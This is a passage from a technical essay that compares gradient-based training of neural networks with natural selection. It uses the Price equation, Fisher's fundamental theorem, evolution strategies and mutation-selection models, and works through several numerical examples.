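This method needs many draws. Salimans and colleagues ran up to 1,440 workers in parallel, and on most Atari games they needed between 3 and 10 times as much data to match an established method. Their implementation also replaces the scores with ranks to keep a few extreme results from dominating, which means the update is no longer strictly an estimate of the gradient of the mean score.

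Researchers have since applied the approach to much larger networks. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576 perturbed copies.

To make such populations practical, Sarkar and colleagues build each grid of noise by multiplying two thin grids of random numbers. They use the formula for Gaussian noise even though the product is not Gaussian. They prove that if the scores are bounded, the resulting error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the width of the thin grids. A non-Gaussian spread therefore does not always ruin the estimate, but one has to check how large an error it causes.

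### How the two gradients converge

The weight-averaged gradient approaches the pointwise gradient as the spread of the weights shrinks. In the two-weight network, suppose w₁ and w₂ have independent Gaussian noise with spread σ around 0.5 and 1, respectively. The weight-averaged slope of the loss for w₁ is then −0.5 + 0.5σ².

| Spread σ | Average slope of the loss for w₁ | Effect of a training step on w₁ |
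|---|---|---|
| 0 (pointwise) | −0.5 | raises it |
| 0.1 | −0.495 | raises it |
| 0.5 | −0.375 | raises it more slowly |
| 1 | 0 | leaves it unchanged |
| 2 | 1.5 | lowers it |

The difference is only 1 per cent when the spread is 0.1, but when the spread is 2, the averaged gradient points the opposite way. This is because large values of w₂ of either sign magnify any error, so a smaller w₁ gives a lower average loss.

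The gap between the gradients depends on the curvature of the slope. If the slope for w₁ changed linearly with w₂, the effects of positive and negative perturbations of w₂ would cancel, and the average would equal the pointwise value at the centre. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a cubic polynomial score, all the second-derivative terms in the gap cancel, leaving only a third-derivative term multiplied by σ²/2.

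The pointwise and weight-averaged gradients can agree even when weights interact strongly, so their agreement is not evidence that the weights act independently. If the score is w₁ × w₂, for example, the effect of changing w₁ depends entirely on w₂. The weight-averaged slope for w₁ is still the mean of w₂, which is also the pointwise slope at the centre of the population.

The number of weights also matters because small perturbations of many weights add up. The typical distance between a perturbed network and the original is about σ times the square root of the number of weights. Sarkar and colleagues show that, as networks grow, the weight-averaged gradient converges to the pointwise gradient if σ shrinks faster than one over that square root. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, the third-derivative terms can persist, and if it shrinks more slowly, the averaged gradient can grow without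 limit for some cubic scores.

For a network with a billion weights, one over the square root of the number of weights is about 0.00003. The theorems describe a limit, so this is only a rough guide to how small the noise would have to be in a particular network. The theorems allow scores with jumps, provided there are none close to the current weights. A score made of flat steps usually meets this condition, but its pointwise gradient is then zero. Noise small enough for the two gradients to agree would therefore remove the blurring that gives evolution strategies a slope to follow.

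Regression slopes in a biological population behave in the same way. Frank points out that as the variation in a population shrinks, the regression of fitness on a set of parameters converges to the gradient. An evolutionary method can therefore follow the pointwise gradient. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that even a single network that undergoes very small random mutations, with a suitable rule for accepting or rejecting them, follows the pointwise gradient plus noise.

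Some methods use random perturbation only to estimate a gradient. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) discusses such methods and chooses the noise distribution to make the estimate as accurate as possible. For that purpose, the difference between the two gradients is an error to minimise. In Fisher's average effect, however, the variation belongs to the population under study, so reducing it would change the average effect itself.

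### Averages over weights and averages over time

Dropout, a common training technique, also averages over weights. For each training example, it switches off a random selection of the network's units, which has the same effect as setting their outgoing weights to zero. The gradient for any remaining weight then comes from a random part of the network, and across many examples it averages over many such parts.

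Under dropout a unit is present or absent, somewhat like an allele, but it has a narrower range of partners than an allele has in a sexual population. In the two-weight network, randomly switching off the middle unit would either leave w₂ at its current value or set it to 0. If that value is 1 and both cases are equally likely, the average slope for w₁ is (w₁ − 1)/2, ignoring dropout's usual rescaling. Training still brings w₁ to 1. The conflict between +1 and −1 cannot arise, because every reduced network uses the same current weights.

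Noise outside the weights does not average the gradient over different weights. Policy gradient methods, for example, train a network by trial and error, choosing actions at random and favouring those that lead to better results. They average over different sequences of actions by one network, so the gradient is still pointwise, taken at a single setting of the weights. Salimans and colleagues contrast these methods with evolution strategies, which put the noise in the weights.

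Momentum, another common technique, averages gradients over time. The program adjusts the weights using a running average, for instance nine-tenths of the old average plus one-tenth of the new gradient. With those proportions, the last ten gradients make up about 65 per cent of the average. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps a similar average and a running average of the squared gradients, which it uses to give each weight its own step size.

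Because the weights change at every step, these running averages do combine gradients from different settings of the weights. Frank argues that past settings provide "a population of parameter vectors" for methods such as Adam, but this population consists of successive versions of one network. If the two-weight network starts with w₂ at 1 and takes small steps, its recent history contains values of w₂ a little above 1 and none near −1, so the average slope for w₁ stays close to the pointwise slope. As training settles, successive versions become almost identical, and the running average becomes a less noisy estimate of the pointwise gradient.

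## What does the Price equation show about selection and learning?

Average effects and gradients are both slopes. A slope shows which way selection or training will push an allele's frequency or a weight, but not how far. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, is a general formula for the size of such changes. It applies to any trait in any population, and Frank uses it to write natural selection and the common training algorithms in one notation.

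### Deriving the equation

Suppose type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of a population and has the trait value zᵢ. Let wᵢ be its relative fitness, meaning its offspring per member divided by the population average, so that the mean of w is 1. In the next generation, the descendants of type i make up a fraction wᵢqᵢ. If their trait value differs from their parents' by Δzᵢ, the population mean changes by

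Δz̄ = Σ wᵢqᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ.

Because the mean of w is 1, the first sum on the right is the covariance of fitness and the trait. The second is the average change from parent to offspring, weighted by fitness. This gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The first term describes selection and the second describes transmission.

For example, half the plants in a population might be 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 14 cm tall and leave three. The average is two offspring, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the covariance of height and fitness is 1 cm. Suppose the offspring of tall plants grow 1 cm shorter than their parents, and the offspring of short plants match theirs. The transmission term is then 0.5 × 1.5 × (−1) = −0.75 cm, and the mean height rises by 0.25 cm. Counting the offspring directly gives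 the same result. A quarter of them are 10 cm tall and three-quarters are 13 cm tall, so their mean height is 12.25 cm, compared with 12 cm for the parents.

The derivation uses only the definitions of an average and of relative fitness. The "types" can therefore be anything that has a share of some total before and after a change, such as alleles, settings of a network's weights, or a language model's possible answers to a question.

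### From the Price equation to a learning rule

In the 2025 paper, Frank takes the trait to be a parameter θ and fits a straight line to relative fitness against θ. The slope f of that line is the covariance divided by the variance, so

Cov(w, θ) = f Var(θ).

Among the plants, relative fitness rises by 1 over a height difference of 4 cm, so the slope is 0.25 per centimetre. The variance of height is 4 cm², and multiplying it by the slope gives the covariance of 1 cm again. With many parameters, f becomes a list of partial slopes and the variance becomes a matrix M of variances and covariances. The selection term is then M f, which is Lande's equation for the change in mean traits. Frank calls f the force and M the metric, because M rescales the movement in each direction.

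The next step splits the transmission term in two:

E(wΔθ) = Cov(w, Δθ) + E(Δθ).

The plants' offspring would be 0.5 cm shorter than their parents on average if all plants reproduced equally. A further 0.25 cm is lost because the plants with shorter offspring are also the ones with more offspring. Frank writes the covariance as a second metric times a second slope, Cβ, and the plain average as γ. Together they form the bias, b. He then adds a noise term ξ that averages zero, which completes what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

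Δθ̄ = M f + b + ξ.

Finally, Frank takes the limit as the population shrinks to a point. The regression slopes then become gradients, and the population's mean becomes the parameter values of a single network.

The difficulty with this last step is that the variances in M shrink as the population narrows. Suppose a parameter has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the slope is 0.5. The variance is 0.0001, so the mean moves by 0.00005 in one generation. Gradient descent with the same slope and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter by 0.05 in one step, a thousand times as far. A population this narrow could match that change only under much stronger selection or over many generations.

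Frank answers that the update depends on the values of M, f, b and ξ, not on where they come from. Another metric can therefore replace the covariance matrix. The algebra allows this, but it means that the Price equation gives the gradient and does not determine the step size. Frank says that natural processes set the metric in evolution, whereas the designer of a learning algorithm chooses it.

### Where the familiar algorithms fit

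| Method | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Regression slopes of fitness on traits | Covariance matrix of the traits | Changes between parents and offspring | Chance differences in reproduction |
| Newton's method | Gradient at one point | Inverse of the loss's curvature | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient at one point | Learning rate, equal for all weights | None | Sampling error from small batches |
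| Adam | Gradient at one point | Learning rate divided by the typical size of recent gradients | Momentum from past gradients | Sampling error from small batches |

Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is (x² + 100y²)/2, a valley that curves a hundred times more sharply across than along. At x = 10 and y = 1, the slopes are 10 and 100. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 takes y to 0 but x only to 9.9. Newton's method divides the slopes by their curvatures, 1 and 100, and reaches the bottom of the valley in one step.

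Frank also treats a population's covariance matrix as an inverse curvature. A trait that varies little has a narrow, sharply curved distribution, and the population moves little in that direction. But Frank's curvature is that of the population's distribution, while Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss. A population with equal variance in x and y would therefore move through the valley in the same direction as gradient descent.

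The two curvatures can agree if performance has shaped the variation. Frank works out one such case, in which the probability of a parameter setting rises exponentially with its performance, and he acknowledges that this distribution is a choice. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is designed to produce the same match. It samples settings from a Gaussian distribution, moves the distribution towards those that score best, and adjusts it to spread further in directions where the performance surface is gently curved. Natural selection has no comparable way of adjusting variation. Strong selection uses up the variation in the direction it favours, and the response slows until mutation or another process restores that variation.

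Frank notes that Adam's metric reflects the size and noisiness of the gradients, not the curvature. If the slopes in the valley stayed at 10 and 100, Adam would move both weights by the same amount.

The Price equation's notation leaves much freedom in how to classify momentum. Frank assigns the carry-over from past gradients in a plain momentum method to γ, the part of the bias unrelated to performance, but assigns the same kind of carry-over in Adam to Cβ, the part related to performance. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* classifies Adam by its metric, alongside stochastic gradient descent and natural gradient descent, and relates these metrics to the noise in the gradients. Because one algorithm can have several decompositions, finding one is weak evidence that the algorithm resembles natural selection.

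Frank also orders the methods by how widely they gather information. Newton's method is at the local end, since its force and metric both come from a single setting of the parameters. Natural selection and CMA-ES are at the population end. Natural gradient descent is in between because it combines the gradient at one point with a metric averaged over a distribution of settings.

Frank places stochastic gradient descent and Adam away from the local end of the scale because they average over batches and past steps, although each gradient they use is calculated at a single point. He adds that where the gradient is nearly flat, noise makes the weights wander, so over time they sample a region much as a population would.

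### Fisher's theorem and the product rule

Frank's 2026 paper starts from the product rule. If z = bx and both factors change, then

Δz = bΔx + x′Δb,

where x′ is the new value of x. The first term is the change in x at the old value of b, and the second is the change in b at the new value of x. Frank shows that the Price equation has this form, with frequencies and trait values as the two factors.

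So does Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the regression that defines average effects, a population's mean fitness is an intercept plus each allele's average effect times its frequency. If bᵢ is the average effect of allele i and pᵢ its frequency, then

Δw̄ = Σ bᵢΔpᵢ + Σ p′ᵢΔbᵢ,

where the second sum includes any change in the intercept. Fisher's theorem concerns only the first sum, which holds the average effects fixed while selection changes the frequencies. It states that this sum equals the additive variance in fitness, when fitness is scaled to a mean of 1.

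The proof starts from the fact that each Δpᵢ is the covariance between fitness and carrying allele i. The first sum is therefore the covariance between fitness and the values on the fitted line. Least squares leaves residuals uncorrelated with the fitted values, so this covariance equals the variance of the fitted values. A variance cannot be negative, so the change that Fisher credited to selection never lowers mean fitness.

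The two-locus example shows what the theorem leaves out. An organism's fitness is 1 if it has neither new allele, 0.9 if it has only A or only B, and 1.2 if it has both. If each allele is independently present in half the organisms, mean fitness is 1 and both average effects are 0.1. Selection raises each allele's frequency from 50 to 52.5 per cent, so the first sum is 2 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.005. The total change in mean fitness also depends on how the organisms reproduce and on their environment.

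| What happens after selection | Average effects held fixed | Change in average effects and intercept | Total change in mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction reshuffles A and B completely | 0.005 | 0.00025 | 0.00525 |
| Offspring copy a parent's whole genotype | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Complete reshuffling, and a harsh winter lowers every fitness by 0.02 | 0.005 | −0.01975 | −0.01475 |

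Fisher attributed only the 0.005 to natural selection. According to Frank, he did so because only the change in allele frequencies survives recombination and passes directly to the next generation. Frank compares this to isolating the effect of gravity on a falling body, whose path also depends on friction and other constraints. Fisher's 1930 book opens with the sentence "Natural Selection is not Evolution", and in 1941 he denied ever having written about the evolution of mean fitness.

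That reasoning depends on recombination. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) points out that in asexual populations selection can act on whole combinations of genes as if they were single units. The distinction between additive and total variance then disappears. In the second row of the table, the total variance in fitness is 0.015, which accounts for the entire change.

The split also depends on which values are the baseline. The product rule works equally well as b′Δx + xΔb, which uses the new average effects and the old frequencies. In the first row of the table, the average effects rise to 0.11, so this version gives 0.0055 for the change in frequencies and −0.00025 for the change in context. The total is still 0.00525, but the contribution of context has changed sign. Economists face the same choice when they split a wage gap into differences in education and differences in how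 much education raises wages. As Frank notes, they have spent decades on questions such as which group should be the reference.

Frank likens Fisher's fixed average effects to the slopes in gradient descent. In the two-weight network with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the loss is 0.125 and the slopes are −0.5 and −0.25. If the slopes stayed fixed during a step with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss would fall by 0.0313. It actually falls by 0.0298, because the slopes change as the weights move.

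With a learning rate of 2, the loss would fall by 0.625 if the slopes stayed fixed, which is more than the whole loss. It actually rises to 0.78. The fixed-slope calculation always predicts an improvement, because the predicted fall equals the learning rate times the sum of the squared slopes. Fisher's 0.005 is the corresponding quantity for selection, and it likewise does not guarantee that mean fitness will rise.

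The parallel with backpropagation is looser. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to calculate slopes, whereas Fisher's theorem takes its slopes from a regression and uses the product rule to divide a change into parts. Selection also has no backward pass, although Frank writes that it works by "implicitly back propagating reproductive success".

Frank says that nonlinear interactions hinder attribution in both processes, but that "things typically work well enough". He does not measure the size of this effect. In the first row of the table and in the network's smaller step, the fixed slopes miss the true change by about 5 per cent. The errors are much larger in the asexual population and in the network's larger step.

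### Covariance within a single network

A network in ordinary training is not a population, but its properties follow an equation of the same form. Let x be any property that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the output for one picture, and let U be performance, meaning minus the loss. If training takes very small steps, each weight moves at a rate equal to the slope of U, so x changes at the rate

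dx/dt = ∇x · ∇U.

The right-hand side multiplies the slopes of x and U for each weight and adds up the products. This sum, which can be called the neural tangent covariance, takes the place of the covariance in the Price equation. If many copies of the network had weights that varied independently with the same small variance, the ordinary covariance of x and U across the copies would be about that variance times ∇x · ∇U.

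In the two-weight network, suppose x is the product w₁w₂, which starts at 0.5. The slopes of x with respect to the two weights are 1 and 0.5, and those of U are 0.5 and 0.25, so the neural tangent covariance is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. With a learning rate of 0.1, x should rise by 0.0625, and it actually rises by 0.0638.

Selection and learning can proceed at different speeds even when their equations share a form. Suppose a single weight w sets the probability of an action to p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and the action earns a reward of 1 while inaction earns nothing. The slope of p with respect to w is p(1 − p), so training raises p at the rate p²(1 − p)². Selection for an allele with a constant advantage raises its frequency, also written p, in proportion to p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the allele's frequency therefore rises about 25 times more slowly than at p = 0.5, while the action's probability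 rises about 640 times more slowly.

Lande's equation has a counterpart too. Let J be a table that lists how strongly each output responds to each weight. The matrix Θ = JJᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel, and each entry measures how far two outputs depend on the same weights. If r holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs, a small training step with learning rate η changes the outputs by

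Δz = −ηΘr.

The informal notes *Fruit of Preterition* compare this with Lande's equation, Δz̄ = Gβ, where G is the covariance matrix of heritable variation in the traits and β is the selection gradient. The notes write G as JVJᵀ, where J now describes how traits respond to genes and V is the covariance matrix of mutations. If mutations affect all genes independently and equally, V is just a scale factor, and G has the same form as the kernel.

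In both equations, training on one output or selecting on one trait can also change another. With inputs of 0.2 and 1.4, the two-weight network starts with outputs of 0.1 and 0.7, while the correct outputs are 0.2 and 1.4. The kernel entry for the second output is 2.45, and the entry linking the two outputs is 0.35. A step that trains only on the second input, with a learning rate of 0.1, should raise the second output by about 0.17. It should also raise the first output by about 0.02, even though the step didn't use the first input.

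The comparison is simplest in the kernel regime, where J stays almost constant throughout training, as it can in very wide networks. Outside that regime, J changes as the weights move, and the equation is accurate only for one small step at a time.

Lande's G describes the existing variation in a population, which past selection and chance have shaped, whereas JVJᵀ describes the variation that new mutations would produce. They match only if the existing variation has the same pattern as the variation from new mutations.

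### Language models as populations of answers

The Price equation applies more directly to language models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats pairs of a prompt and a possible answer as the population. A pair's frequency is its probability, and its relative fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A trait can be any score for the pair. If the score depends only on the text, it stays the same when the model changes, so the transmission term is zero.

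Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They ran the training three times at each level of suggestion reliability, then measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. Wrong suggestions ended up with almost no influence when the suggestions had been right 10 or 25 per cent of the time in training. At 75 and 90 per cent, two of the three models at each level came to follow nearly every wrong suggestion. Averaged over the three runs, the Price equation's estimates came within 0.016 of the measured change.

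A second experiment tracked 15 features of another model's internal activity. Such features can change meaning during training, so Soubki and colleagues froze the layers that produced them, which again made the transmission term zero. The correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98.

Soubki and colleagues call the spread of an unrewarded trait "hitchhiking". They compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's silver fox experiment, which began in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

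The close agreement suggests that a limited sample of answers is enough to estimate the terms of the Price equation. It is not evidence for the equation itself, which is true by definition. The estimates also require the updated model, because relative fitness compares probabilities before and after the step. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not forecast them. A forecast would also need a rule for how the model and the trait measurements will change.

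### What an identity leaves open

The same limitation applies to every use of the Price equation. It gave the mean height of the next generation of plants only because the example specified how many offspring each plant left and how tall the offspring grew. Calculating the mean for the generation after that would require new figures. To predict evolution, a biologist has to specify what determines fitness, what variation exists, and how offspring differ from their parents.

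*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows what such assumptions add. It derives the Price equation for a model with mutation and concludes that mean fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low. Suppose one type leaves two offspring and another leaves one, and a tenth of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the other type. Mean fitness then rises when the fitter type makes up less than 80 per cent of the population and falls when it makes up more. The Price equation holds in both cases, and the prediction of a rise or fall comes from the assumed fitnesses and mutation rate.

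*The problem with the price equation* (2020) goes further, arguing that the equation is so general that its terms become meaningless, except in certain cases such as some simple linear models. *The Generalized Price Equation* derives a separate identity for every statistical model that might have produced the data. All of these identities are true, but the terms of each have a meaningful interpretation only if its model is the right one. The regression form of the original equation is the identity for the simplest linear model.

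The two-locus example confirms this. The usual regression gives A an average effect of +0.1. If the regression also includes a term for carrying both A and B, it matches the fitnesses exactly, and the coefficient of A becomes −0.1, the effect of A without B. These coefficients stay the same when the allele frequencies change. With complete reshuffling, the first sum now contains the whole change of 0.00525, rather than only 0.005. Both versions are arithmetically correct, so choosing between them requires a view about how the genes work or about which question the analysis should answer.

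A long dispute over Hamilton's rule for social behaviour raises similar issues. According to the rule, helping a relative spreads if the benefit times the relatedness exceeds the cost. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* cites biologists who hold that the rule almost never applies and others who consider it as general as natural selection. It traces the claim of generality to later derivations that use the Price equation, not to Hamilton's original argument. *The Value of Price* derives the equation as a theorem from basic concepts and concludes that it describes evolution without explaining it.

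Grimmer similarly criticizes Frank's law as "taxonomic rather than generative". The law can be used to label the parts of an algorithm, but not to identify a fitness landscape or mode of reproduction that would produce it. Grimmer's main objection is that Frank adds the noise term without deriving it from genetic drift, the random change in a finite population. In Grimmer's own model of asexual evolution, the noise must match the mutation rate and the change in the population's variance, and Adam counts as a simulation of evolution only if its momentum is altered.

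Frank accepts much of this. He calls the law a notational partition, "not an empirical hypothesis", and says its value lies in the insight and unity it brings. He also agrees that the Price equation defines relative fitness from the change in frequencies it describes. He distinguishes this descriptive use from two others. In an inductive use, observed changes provide evidence about unknown forces. In a deductive use, a known rule for performance determines the next state, as the loss function does in training.

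Frank and the critics therefore largely agree that the Price equation is an identity, but disagree about how useful an identity is. Soubki and colleagues did use the notation to track traits that the reward did not target. But any process that changes an average will fit the equation, including one that makes performance worse. Deriving a training rule from a model of mutation, inheritance and reproduction would be stronger evidence that training resembles evolution.

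## How far is gradient descent like natural selection?

One simple procedure of mutation and selection produces gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues start with a single network and add an independent Gaussian random number with spread σ to each weight. They then measure the change in the loss, ΔU. If the loss has not risen, they keep the mutated network. If it has risen, they keep the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise go back to the old one. Then they repeat the process. β sets how strict the selection is.

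### Why trial and error follows the gradient

Pair each mutation ε with its mirror image −ε, which is equally likely to come up. Suppose ε lowers the loss by a small amount D. The procedure always accepts ε. It accepts −ε, which raises the loss by D, with a probability of about 1 − βD. The average move from the pair is therefore

[ε − (1 − βD)ε] / 2 = βDε/2.

For small mutations D is −ε · ∇U, and averaging over all possible mutations gives

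average step = −(βσ²/2) ∇U.

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. In the two-weight network with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the slope of the loss for w₁ is −0.5. If σ is 0.01 and β is 20, the learning rate is 0.001, and w₁ rises by an average of 0.0005 per trial. The random movement in a single trial is about 0.01, 20 times as large, but the average rise adds up faster. Over 1,000 trials, the rise would come to 0.5 if the slope stayed the same, while the random movement would come to about 0.3.

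If β is infinite, the procedure accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss. The average step is then in the direction of steepest descent, and its length, σ/√(2π) or about 0.4σ, no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues tested this strict version on two networks that had to reproduce a sine wave. One had 90 weights in a single hidden layer, and the other had 7,489 parameters and eight hidden layers. Individual runs scattered around the path that gradient descent takes when its steps are rescaled to a fixed length. Averaging the weights over 100 runs of the deeper network gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. With a finite β of 1,000, single runs of a third network looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs still followed it. The match weakened as the mutations grew larger, and eventually broke down.

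The runs were repeated only to average out the noise. Each run followed its own noisy version of the gradient and did not compete or exchange weights with the others, so the procedure needs no population.

*Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) reaches the same result for a similar procedure and describes backpropagation as a special case of mutation and selection. Larger mutations can do things that a gradient cannot, such as jumping over a region of high loss. Grimmer gives the example of a maze in which every genotype in the corridors is equally fit, every genotype in the walls dies, and the exit leads to higher fitness. Gradient descent that started in a corridor would stay where it was, because the slope there is zero. A mutating population spreads along the corridors until some of its members reach the exit.

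### From one network to a living population

Grimmer calls Whitelam and colleagues' result "scientifically inert for the evolutionary biologist" because β and the acceptance rule come from the physics of heat. Organisms do not compare themselves with a mutant and then decide which of the two will exist. In a more biological version of the result, a parent has two offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to survive and become the next parent. The average step again points along the fitness gradient, but only under conditions that real populations do not meet.

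| Condition | Living populations |
|---|---|
| The fitness of a genotype never changes | Climates, predators and competitors change |
| Genes vary continuously and their number is fixed | DNA has discrete letters, and genomes gain and lose stretches of it |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some mutations are much more common than others |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | Some mutations have large effects |
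| Only one lineage survives at a time | Many individuals reproduce at once |
| Genes do not recombine | Most animals and plants recombine their genes |

The last two conditions can be replaced by the condition that genes eventually mix throughout a large population. Each mutation then spreads to every member or dies out, according to its own effect on fitness. This lets the comparison include recombination, but only because the mutations are vanishingly small. If two changes shrink to a thousandth of their size, their separate effects shrink about a thousandfold and the interaction between them about a millionfold. In the limit, an allele does equally well in every background in the population, so the model no longer includes the variation between backgrounds that made credit hard to assign.

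In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic start from an established population genetics model. They assume strong selection and mutations so rare that each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives. These assumptions give a better biological reason for considering one mutation at a time. Their proof that the result approaches gradient descent still requires small steps, and also an unlimited number of random mutations to choose from at each step.

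### The noise is different

Stochastic gradient descent differs from gradient descent with noise added because its noise comes from the random choice of training examples and can correlate the movements of different weights.

For instance, suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂, and the correct answer is 0 for half the training examples and 2 for the rest. The weights add up to 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for each weight is +1 when the answer is 0 and −1 when it is 2, so both average slopes are zero. With one example per step and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step either lowers both weights by 0.1 or raises both by 0.1. Later steps will differ in size, but each will still move both weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights never changes.

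Random mutation changes the two weights independently. The loss depends only on their sum, so selection doesn't stop their difference from drifting. After 5,000 accepted mutations with a spread of 0.01, the difference would typically have changed by about 1. Gradient descent and mutation with selection therefore take the same step on average but produce different combinations of weights.

A defender of the comparison can reply that selection also works on samples. Organisms face particular winters and predators, so a more realistic model would test each mutation in a randomly drawn environment, which could produce correlated movements.

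In the simplest model, the strict procedure tests each small mutation on one randomly drawn example. A mutation that raises both weights passes if the answer is 2 and fails if it is 0, and a mutation that lowers both does the opposite. Any other mutation that changes the sum also passes on one answer and fails on the other, so each has an even chance of passing, and the two weights move independently. Their movements become correlated if each example, or environment, lasts longer. If the example changed only once every 100 trials, the movements of the two weights over each such period would have a correlation of about 0.94.

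A large population can produce the correlation within a generation. In Grimmer's model of asexual evolution, each generation may face a new environment, such as a desert, a swamp or a city. The population's mean moves by its variance times the slope of log fitness in that environment. If w₁ and w₂ had equal variance and equal slopes, their means would move together, as in stochastic gradient descent. The reply therefore holds for a large population or a slowly changing environment, but not for a single parent that faces a new environment with every mutation.

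Step sizes also differ. On a slope a hundred times gentler, ordinary gradient descent takes steps a hundred times smaller, while the strict mutation procedure moves at the same average speed. Common training methods such as Adam also rescale their steps, so the two procedures may still be similar. But anyone who calls them mathematically equivalent needs to say which version of gradient descent they mean, since the choice of version affects the result of training.

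The proofs show that selection can follow a gradient without calculus, but they are weak evidence of any closer similarity to gradient descent. The models make mutations equally likely in every direction, so only the loss can favour one direction over another. When mutations are very small, their effect on the loss depends only on its slope, so the average step must follow the gradient. Any method that tries nearby settings in this way and prefers the better ones would give the same result.

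### Learning from survivors

Backpropagation computes a separate slope for each weight, but selection works with much less information. A mutated network survives or fails as a whole, so its survival does not show which of the changes helped.

Suppose all the weights in a network matter equally, and the strict procedure accepts a small mutation. With two weights, each has a 75 per cent chance of having moved in the direction that lowers the loss. With 100 weights the chance is about 53 per cent, and with 10,000 it is about 50.3 per cent. Nearly half the changes in an accepted mutation of a large network are therefore harmful, and they survive because the others slightly outweigh them. The harmful changes cancel out only over many accepted mutations.

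Selection can train a network with thousands of parameters, although the argument above suggests that it should be hopelessly slow in large networks. Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits by testing only 20 random changes at each step. After 800 steps it passed 60 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. It did so even though they calculate that random search has no realistic chance of coming within 30 degrees of the gradient's direction in more than 100 dimensions. At exactly 100, fewer than one random direction in 10³⁰ comes that close.

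They suggest that many different directions are good enough. In their network, the steps that gradient descent would take from different batches of four examples were mostly about 80 degrees apart, so a random change would only need to be close to one of them. But the training data contained about 15,000 such batches, and having 15,000 suitable directions instead of one would barely improve such small odds.

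A mutation does not have to land near the gradient to be useful, however. Half of all sufficiently small mutations lower the loss. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, explains the speed of selection by how much harm the rest of the mutation does. Movement across the slope costs little where the loss surface is flat and a great deal where it curves sharply. Whitelam estimates how many times slower the strict procedure is than gradient descent as

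2π × (sum of the curvatures in all directions) / (largest curvature).

In a network with a million weights and equal curvature in every direction, the slowdown would be about 6 million. In trained networks, a few directions usually curve sharply and most are nearly flat. If the second-sharpest direction curves half as much as the sharpest, the third a third as much, and so on, the slowdown is only about 90. The rates at which measured curvatures fall off would put the slowdown between roughly 25 and 470. Whitelam presents this as a scaling argument because it assumes a bowl-shaped surface with fixed curvature, which real networks may not have.

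Testing more mutants per generation helps only a little. Keeping the best of 100 gives about six times as much progress per generation as testing one, but takes 100 times as many evaluations. Whitelam still recommends gradient methods wherever the loss is well behaved, and sees selection as useful mainly where gradients are unavailable or unreliable.

### Two modules that must agree

The difference between calculating slopes and testing mutants is clearest when two parts have to change together. Suppose a network contains two identical modules and a unit that compares their outputs. If the outputs match, the unit passes them on, and if they differ, the network's answer is useless. A random mutation will almost never change both modules in the same way, so selection tends to leave them unchanged. Gradient descent might seem to do the same, since each slope describes the effect of changing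 one weight while the others stay fixed.

In fact gradient descent can change both modules at once. Let the modules' outputs be a and b, and let the loss be

L = (1 − (a + b)/2)²/2 + 50(a − b)².

The first term is lowest when the outputs a and b average 1, and the second penalises any difference between them. When both are 0, the penalty is at its minimum, so its slope is zero. The first term has a slope of −0.5 with respect to each output, so gradient descent raises them by the same amount and they stay equal.

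The penalty still slows training. With a learning rate above 0.01, any disagreement would grow with each step. At 0.005, gradient descent needs about 1,800 steps to bring both outputs within 1 per cent of their best value. Without the penalty, it could do this in one step with a learning rate of 2.

Mutation can sometimes lower the loss too. If each output mutates independently with a spread of 0.05, the loss falls in about 12 per cent of trials. With a spread of 0.0001, it falls in about 49 per cent, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the disagreement while the benefit shrinks only in proportion to the change. Modules with thousands of weights can disagree in many more ways, so the mutations would have to be smaller still. The size of the mutations protects the modules from selection, and this protection disappears as mutations shrink towards zero, the same limit in which selection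 follows the gradient.

This reasoning applies to smooth penalties. If the smallest mismatch made the loss jump, gradient descent would have no slope to follow at the point of agreement.

### Partners and copies

Sexual reproduction separates alleles that happen to occur together. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of the population carried both A and B, 6 percentage points more than expected by chance. If the two loci are on different chromosomes and mating is random, recombination halves this excess every generation. Without selection, it would fall below a hundredth of a percentage point in ten generations. An allele that spread because of the alleles it happened to occur with would therefore soon have to do well alongside others to keep spreading.

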